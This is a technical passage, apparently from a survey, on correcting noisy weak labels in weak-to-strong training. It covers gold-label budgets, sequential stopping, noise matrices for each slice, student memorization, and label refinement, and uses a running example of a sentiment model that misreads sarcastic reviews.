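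How many labels were saved depended on the slice and the classifier. With a linear classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for slices such as comments about women or Christians, which often contain telltale words, but "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000. The figure of 250 labels comes from the most accurate combination Zhang and colleagues tried on "disagree", so a team that can't compare as many combinations will probably need more.

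These labels mark slice membership, and Zhang and colleagues already had true labels for every comment, so the 2% is not the share of gold labels a team needs to audit a supervisor. Once someone at the shop has suggested sarcasm as the problem, annotators can mark reviews as sarcastic or not without recording the customer's real opinion. A few hundred of these marks could train the membership rule, but the shop would still need gold labels to measure the error rate inside the slice. It would also need marks on some randomly chosen reviews to check the rule's precision, because uncertainty sampling mostly selects borderline cases.

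### Buying training examples

*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) estimates how many new training examples to buy for each slice. It trains a model on samples of increasing size and fits a learning curve to each slice, $\text{loss}=b\,x^{-a}$, where $x$ is the number of examples in the slice. It then chooses the purchases within a fixed budget that minimize the predicted losses plus a penalty for slices with above-average loss. With $a=0.5$, for example, 40 more examples would cut the loss by 29% in a slice that has 40, but by only 11% in a slice that has 160.

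Buying examples for one slice can change the model's accuracy on the others, so Tae and Whang refit the curves as data arrived, which worked better than planning all the purchases at once. Slice Tuner is designed for buying new examples, not checking existing weak labels, but the same reasoning applies to gold labels that the student will train on. The shop could hardly fit the curves, though, since Tae and Whang used 500 validation examples per slice.

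### When to stop, and how to split the budget

Deciding whether to flip a slice takes fewer labels than measuring its error rate. The shop could check randomly chosen sarcastic reviews one at a time and stop when wrong weak labels outnumber right ones by four, or the reverse. If the true error rate is 70%, this takes about 9 labels on average and leads to the wrong decision 3% of the time, compared with about 15% for a fixed sample of 10. If the slice is a false alarm with an error rate of 18%, the rule stops after about 6 labels on average and flips the slice by mistake only 0.2% of the time. This rule is a simple case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

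Error rates closer to 50% need a larger lead. With the imperfect membership rule from the earlier example, 57% of the weak labels in the predicted slice are wrong, and a lead of four would give the wrong decision about a quarter of the time. A lead of eight would reduce that to just under 10% but take about 46 labels. A cap of perhaps 40 labels is sensible, because a slice still undecided by then probably has an error rate close to 50%, and flipping its weak labels would change little.

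The share of weak labels found wrong when checking stops is a biased estimate of the slice's error rate. If the true rate is 70%, the first four labels checked have a 24% chance of all being wrong, which would give an estimate of 100%. A team that wants a noise matrix for the slice has to measure the rate with more gold labels.

For the overall error rate, a team can stop when the standard error is small enough. After active testing, Berrada and colleagues estimate the error of a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, so it would be prudent to keep labeling somewhat past the target. A search for new slices has no similar stopping point, but random labels limit how large a missed slice is likely to be. If 100 random reviews include none of a certain kind, the shop can be 95% confident that this kind makes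 up less than about 3% of the pool. Ruling out a group as small as the 50 foreign-language reviews would take about 600 random reviews.

With 200 labels, the shop could begin with 100 random reviews. On average, these would include 14 wrong weak labels on sarcastic reviews and 4 on others, enough for a careful reader to suspect sarcasm as a source of the errors. About 9 fresh sarcastic reviews would then usually be enough to decide whether to flip the slice's labels. Another 60 would measure the slice's error rate with a standard error of 5.9 points, close to the 5.5 from Neyman allocation, and the last 30 or so labels could go to random reviews outside the slice. If new reviews keep arriving, the shop should keep labeling some at random, because customers may start to write in ways that are new to the supervisor.

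## Whether better-corrected labels produce a better student

A team uses gold labels to estimate a noise matrix or a trust score to make the student more accurate. Correction methods are based on the assumption that describing the supervisor's errors more accurately will improve the student, but the measured gains from refining a matrix are often small. Hendrycks and colleagues gained less than a percentage point by replacing an estimated matrix with the true one, and Xia and colleagues gained between 0.2 and 1.3 points by using three matrices instead of one.

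In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption by giving forward correction the true noise matrix, so that estimation errors could not affect the result. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy peaked early, above an uncorrected student's, and then fell. After prolonged training, the correction gave no benefit.

### Why the true matrix stops helping

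The proof that forward correction works assumes unlimited data, in which every kind of review turns up many times with a mix of right and wrong labels. In a real pool each review appears once, with one label, and a large network can memorize the reviews one by one. Feng and colleagues work out what such a network learns. For a review with weak label $j$, the loss is lowest when $\sum_i T_{ij}p_i$ is highest. That sum is a weighted average of the entries in column $j$ of the matrix, so the student does best by putting all its confidence on the class with the largest entry:

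$$k^*(j)=\arg\max_i T_{ij}.$$

The entries in the "positive" column of the shop's global matrix are 0.82 and 0.18. The student therefore memorizes "positive" for every review with a positive weak label, as it would without the correction.

Forward correction slows this down. Suppose the student gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the weak label is negative. The ordinary loss pulls that probability toward 0. The corrected loss pulls it only toward 0.66, the chance that the review is positive given the label and the student's prediction. But once the prediction drops to 0.66, the target falls to 0.30, and once the prediction reaches 0.30, the target falls to 0.09. Early in training, similar reviews with correct labels keep the prediction high, but they stop doing so when the network can fit each review separately.

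Feng and colleagues also prove that a noisy label carries less information than a correct one, and that no correction can recover the difference. In the shop's case, a correct label carries one bit. A weak label carries 0.32 bits if the shop knows only the overall error rate of 18%. If it also knows which reviews are sarcastic, a weak label carries 0.71 bits on an ordinary review and 0.12 on a sarcastic one, or 0.59 on average. Knowing the slice nearly doubles the information in the weak labels, but a weak label on a sarcastic review still carries only about an eighth as much information as a correct one.

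Matrices estimated from the data lead to the same collapse. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* tested two methods that estimate a single matrix without gold labels, T-Revision and VolMinNet. On tissue slides with 50% random noise, T-Revision peaked at 91.2% accuracy and ended at 52.4%, while an uncorrected student peaked at 93.8% and ended at 52.3%. The final figures are close to the share of training labels that were correct, which is what memorization would produce. The pattern was similar when the noise depended on the input:

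| Method | Best epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.6 | 76.3 | 56.5 |
| T-Revision | 74.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| VolMinNet | 77.2 | 72.2 | 54.0 |
| Co-Teaching | 91.9 | 89.6 | 86.5 |

*Student's accuracy on tissue slides with 50% input-dependent noise, in percent.*

Stopping training at the right time raised accuracy by about 20 points, while the better of the two matrix methods raised peak accuracy by less than one point. Co-Teaching, which trains on low-loss examples, did far better, although the benchmark supplied it with the true noise rate. The benchmark also provides some evidence for the usual assumption, since VolMinNet was usually more accurate when its matrix had smaller errors. But the noise rate varied across that comparison, and more noise would make both the matrix and the student worse even if neither affected the other.

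### Memorization with a matrix for each slice

Feng and colleagues allow the noise matrix to vary with the input, so their argument also covers separate matrices for each slice. A student that memorizes uses only the position of the largest entry in each column. For the sarcastic reviews, that entry belongs to the opposite class, so the student memorizes the reverse of each weak label and is right 70% of the time. It would then be right on 90% of the shop's whole pool, compared with 82% under the global matrix. The slice matrix still helps when the student memorizes, but by less than the 20 points the shop could gain by stopping training in time.

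Other slices would lose the benefit entirely. The table assumes that positive and negative reviews are equally common in a slice and that the student can tell them apart. "General pattern" means the student has learned how each kind of review is usually labeled, and "memorized" means it has fitted each label separately.

| Wrong labels, positive / negative reviews | General pattern, no correction | General pattern, slice matrix | Memorized, no correction | Memorized, slice matrix |
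|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 60% / 5% | 50 | 100 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 40% / 40% | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

*Student's accuracy within the slice, in percent.*

In the middle row, the supervisor might be misreading understated praise but not understated complaints. The slice matrix fixes all of these errors if the student stops training before it memorizes the labels, and none if it memorizes them. With two classes, a matrix changes what the student memorizes only if the two error rates in the slice add up to more than 100%. In the last row, the matrix changes the student's confidence but never its answer.

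Many papers on noise matrices rule out the case in the top row by assumption. De Juan and colleagues, for example, assume that each weak label is more likely to appear on an example of its own class than on one of any other class. If that holds in every slice, the largest entry in each column belongs to the weak label's own class. A student that memorizes will then reproduce the weak labels, however accurately the team estimates the matrices.

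With more classes, even a correct matrix can damage some of them. Feng and colleagues give an example with birds, dogs and cats:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.45&0.05\\0.25&0.40&0.35\\0.33&0.33&0.34\end{pmatrix}$$

The most common label for each animal is the right one, but the largest entry in the "dog" column is in the bird row, and the largest in the "cat" column is in the dog row. A memorizing student therefore turns every "dog" label into "bird" and every "cat" label into "dog", and it never predicts "cat". If the three animals are equally common, its accuracy is 43%, barely above the 41% of the weak labels. A matrix based on a few gold labels per row could easily have its largest entries in the wrong places by chance, and the student would then relabel a whole group of examples because of one or two gold labels.

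### Frozen features and early stopping

Feng and colleagues tried to keep the student near its early peak by making memorization harder. They started from an encoder that had learned image features without labels, and they used mixup, which trains on blends of two images with the same blend of their labels. In one version they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top, and in another they trained both.

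| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-10, 90% noise | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 69.0 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 63.3 | 42.9 | 69.8 |
| Mixup alone | 87.1 | 71.6 | 52.2 | 71.3 |
| Correction, mixup, frozen encoder | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.5 | 61.9 |
| Correction, mixup, trained encoder | 88.8 | 78.5 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| DivideMix | 94.6 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 74.8 |

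*Student's accuracy, in percent.*

At 90% noise, the frozen version nearly doubled the accuracy of plain forward correction. But the comparison changes the encoder and adds mixup at the same time, and it doesn't include a frozen encoder with mixup but no matrix. In a separate test with a linear classifier on a pretrained encoder, the true matrix clearly improved accuracy at high noise rates, so the matrix probably accounts for some of the gain.

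On Clothing1M, whose label errors arose naturally, the frozen version did worse than no correction at all, perhaps because a linear classifier on fixed features can't separate similar garments. The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that fixed features limit accuracy, since with only 20% noise the frozen version reached 88.1% and the trained one 95.6%. The shop would face the same tradeoff. A frozen text encoder would make it hard for the student to memorize individual reviews, but if the encoder's features don't represent sarcasm, the student can't use a separate matrix for sarcastic reviews.

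Early stopping is simpler, but the shop would have to choose the stopping point using gold labels. Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on weak labels would favor the wrong student, because a student that reads every review literally agrees with 90% of the shop's weak labels (95% on ordinary reviews and 70% on sarcastic ones), while a student that is always right agrees with only 82%. With 200 gold reviews, an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of 2.7 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse like the one on tissue slides but too large to choose between two good checkpoints. Memorization may also be a smaller problem for a large pretrained student, since Burns and colleagues advised only a few passes over the weak labels.

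### When a student corrects its supervisor unaided

A student can also correct weak labels without any noise model. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains this through neighbors, which are inputs that a good student should treat alike, such as paraphrases of the same review. If a review has a wrong label but most of its paraphrases have correct ones, a student that gives them all the same answer will have a lower training loss when that answer is correct.

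The theorem applies separately to parts of the data that share one true class. Let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate in a part, and let $d$ be the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels there. The number $c$ measures how well the correct labels reach the wrong ones. Roughly, if a large set contains a share $s$ of the correctly labeled inputs, its neighbors must include more than a share $cs$ of the wrongly labeled inputs. For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer, and as long as $d$ is not too large,

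$$\text{student's error}\;\le\; d+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right).$$

With $\alpha$ = 10%, $d$ = 10% and $c$ = 1, the student's error is at most 5%, half the supervisor's. With $c$ = 0, the bound is 20%, which does not guarantee any improvement. The full theorem adds a term for inputs on which the student answers inconsistently.

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that looked for the words "incredible" and "horrible", and their student was a linear classifier on sentence embeddings.

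| True class | Measured $c$ | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33 | 37 | 35 |

*Errors in percent, on reviews that the rule labeled. The student's error is the worst of five runs, and the bound is a tighter version of the one above.*

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews and none on positive ones, as expected from the bounds. Although it had trained only on reviews containing at least one of the two words, it also classified reviews containing neither, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

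A coherent slice in which most labels are wrong violates the theorem's conditions. This is an inference from the theorem, which Lang and colleagues did not test on error slices. They assume that $\alpha$ is below one half in every part, but it is 70% among the shop's sarcastic positive reviews. Treating all positive reviews as one part lowers $\alpha$ to 18%, but then $c$ is too small. If sarcastic reviews have only other sarcastic reviews as neighbors, the correctly labeled ordinary reviews make up 93% of all correctly labeled reviews but can be neighbors of only 22% of the mislabeled ones, so $c$ is at most 0.24. For a student that takes all sarcasm literally, $d$ is 10% and the bound on its error is 21.5%. Its actual error is 20%, compared with 18% for the supervisor.

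Slice correction should therefore matter most in coherent slices that are mostly wrong. The student can often correct wrong labels without help when they are scattered among correctly labeled neighbors. Reversing the labels on the sarcastic examples lowers the slice's error rate to 30%, so the assumption about $\alpha$ holds again.

The inference depends on what counts as a neighbor. For text, Lang and colleagues use paraphrases, and a plain paraphrase of sarcastic praise is sincere praise, which the supervisor usually labels correctly. A student that treats the two alike might correct the slice unaided, even if the reviews form a tight cluster in the shop's audit embedding. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so a student may also succeed when those conditions don't hold.

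Lang and colleagues also object to describing a weak model's mistakes as noise. A model normally gives each input one fixed label, which is either right or wrong. The 70% in the shop's slice matrix is a share of reviews, and running the sentiment model again would return the same labels. One remedy for memorization is to collect more noisy labels per input. When Feng and colleagues increased the number per image from one to ten, a student trained with forward correction came close to one trained on perfectly selected correct labels. To do the same, the shop would need several supervisors that make different mistakes on the same reviews.

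### Which errors the student inherits

Correcting label errors doesn't improve the student if it wouldn't have learned those errors anyway. If the shop corrected all 400 wrong labels on ordinary reviews, label accuracy would rise from 82% to 86%, but the accuracy of a student that learns the general pattern would stay at 80%, because it already gets those reviews right. Reversing the labels on sarcastic reviews instead would raise label accuracy to 90% and the student's accuracy to 100%.

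Li and Cai give an exact version of this for students that learn linearly with squared loss. In the simplest case, the matrix $P$ keeps the part of any set of labels that the student can represent. If $e$ is the supervisor's error and $A$ is the error the student would have after training on correct labels, then

$$\text{student's error}=A+\lVert Pe\rVert^2 .$$

The rest of the supervisor's error, $\lVert (I-P)e\rVert^2$, disappears in training. For example, one supervisor might have an error of 5, of which the student can represent 1, and another an error of 3, all of which the student can represent. The student does better with the less accurate supervisor because it inherits an error of 1 instead of 3. In a simulation with structured errors, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred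 direction. Li and Cai built these supervisors artificially and do not establish how often real supervisors show this pattern.

The same theory suggests that a few gold labels are enough to choose between supervisors. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ gold labels, the expected extra error from choosing the supervisors' weights imperfectly is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, however many features the student has. For three sentiment models, 200 gold labels and classes coded as +1 and −1, the extra error is at most 0.01, on a scale where always predicting 0 has an error of 1. But each supervisor has a single weight for the whole pool, so the weights can't reverse the labels in one slice. A random gold set may also contain no examples of a rare group, and Li and Cai show that the resulting error can remain large even when the rest of the problem looks favorable.

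Supervisor accuracy still matters in practice. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia students to recognize which of two chatbot answers is less harmful, and found that students did better under larger supervisors. They also proved that the student's loss can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. A student that closely matches its labels therefore can't be much better than they are, so more accurate labels help it.

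The student's gain over its supervisor also depends on the makeup of the pool. Liu and colleagues compared a minority group's share of the supervisor's finetuning data with its share of the pool. In their theory, a student with enough weak labels always beats its supervisor when the two shares are equal. As the squared difference between the shares grows, the gain tends to shrink, and it can vanish even with unlimited weak labels. Both models in this theory can represent the truth, and the student's advantage is that it needs less data to find it. If sarcastic reviews made up 2% of the sentiment model's training data but 20% of the pool, the theory would predict a smaller gain than if the shares matched.

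Their remedy was to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident. This consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training across ten pairs of models, on image benchmarks such as Waterbirds. For the shop, it would probably amount to dropping the slice of sarcastic reviews. An uncorrected student is about 95% confident on ordinary reviews and 70% confident on sarcastic ones, so the most confident examples would include almost no sarcasm.

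### Letting the student refine the labels

A team can use the strong model to improve the weak labels instead of correcting them with gold data. In label refinement, the strong model is given some weakly labeled examples and writes a new label for each input. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this method by assuming that every answer comes from one of several hidden concepts, such as a style or a way of reading the question. It also assumes that the strong model has already learned these concepts, so the weak labels only have to indicate which one to use.

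Refinement leaves an error that more data can't remove, because the strong model never becomes completely sure of the concept. If $q(k'\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $k'$ is the right one for input $x$, the refined labels use concept $k$ with probability

$$\hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid x)\,P(\text{model infers }k\mid x,\ \text{right concept is }k').$$

The last factor works like a noise matrix for concepts. If the model infers the right concept 90% of the time, a tenth of the refined labels will come from a wrong concept, no matter how many inputs it relabels. In this theoretical model, training directly on the weak labels also leaves a permanent error, because the student learns the supervisor's bias.

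Somerstep and colleagues show that an idealized procedure can avoid both problems. It identifies the concepts separately in the strong model's outputs and in the weak labels, matches them, and then uses the strong model's own version of the chosen concept. They tested a simple form of it by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from the outputs of smaller models. They clustered GPT-4o-mini's own answers with k-means, picked the cluster closest to the weak outputs, and finetuned the model on that cluster. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Training on the weak outputs lowered its accuracy, and refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona.

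The matching step requires the weak version of each concept to resemble that concept more than any other. The shop's labels probably don't meet this requirement. If the two candidate concepts are "what the customer thinks" and "what the words literally say", the weak labels agree with the literal reading on 90% of reviews and with the customer's opinion on 82%. Both refinement and the idealized procedure would then favor the literal reading. A few gold labels could show which concept is intended if the strong model can apply either one on request. The two readings differ only on sarcastic reviews, and ten random gold reviews have an 89% chance of including at least one.

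### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a global matrix, a matrix for each slice and a score for each example using the same gold labels and a modern pretrained student. Existing comparisons each cover part of this. Xia and colleagues compared one matrix with several but used no gold set. Zheng and colleagues gave a global matrix and two methods for individual examples the same gold labels but didn't test slices. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used modern language models as students, but they tested no matrix and had a far larger gold set than most teams can afford. Feng and colleagues compared the true matrix with perfect selection of correct labels. Perfect selection requires knowing which individual labels are right, far more information than a matrix contains, so its advantage doesn't show that a realistic trust score would beat the matrix.

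A direct comparison would use a real weak model as the supervisor and a recent language model as the student. Each method would get the same number of gold labels, perhaps 50, 200 or 1,000, and would have to use only those labels for everything, including deciding when to stop training.

| Method | Use of the gold labels |
|---|---|
| No correction, then finetuning on the gold set | Training examples |
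| Global matrix | Estimating one set of error rates |
| Matrix for each discovered slice | Finding slices and estimating their error rates |
| Matrix for each random group of the same size | Estimating error rates |
| Trust scores | Training and checking the scorer |

The random groups would show whether any gain comes from the slices or just from more matrices. Two further runs, one with the true slices and one with the true error rates as well, would separate mistakes in finding slices from mistakes in estimating rates. The finetuning baseline is necessary because it can be hard to beat, and the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues did only slightly better. When there are several supervisors, a majority vote can also be a strong baseline. Lang and colleagues cite results in which most methods of combining labeling functions did not significantly beat it once the final classifier had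 been trained.

The experiment would also have to report accuracy for each slice. Raising the student's accuracy from 30% to 70% in a slice that makes up 5% of the data changes overall accuracy by only 2 points, which variation between training runs could easily hide. With 500 correctly labeled test examples from the slice, the standard error of the student's accuracy there would be about 2 points, so a 40-point improvement would be obvious.
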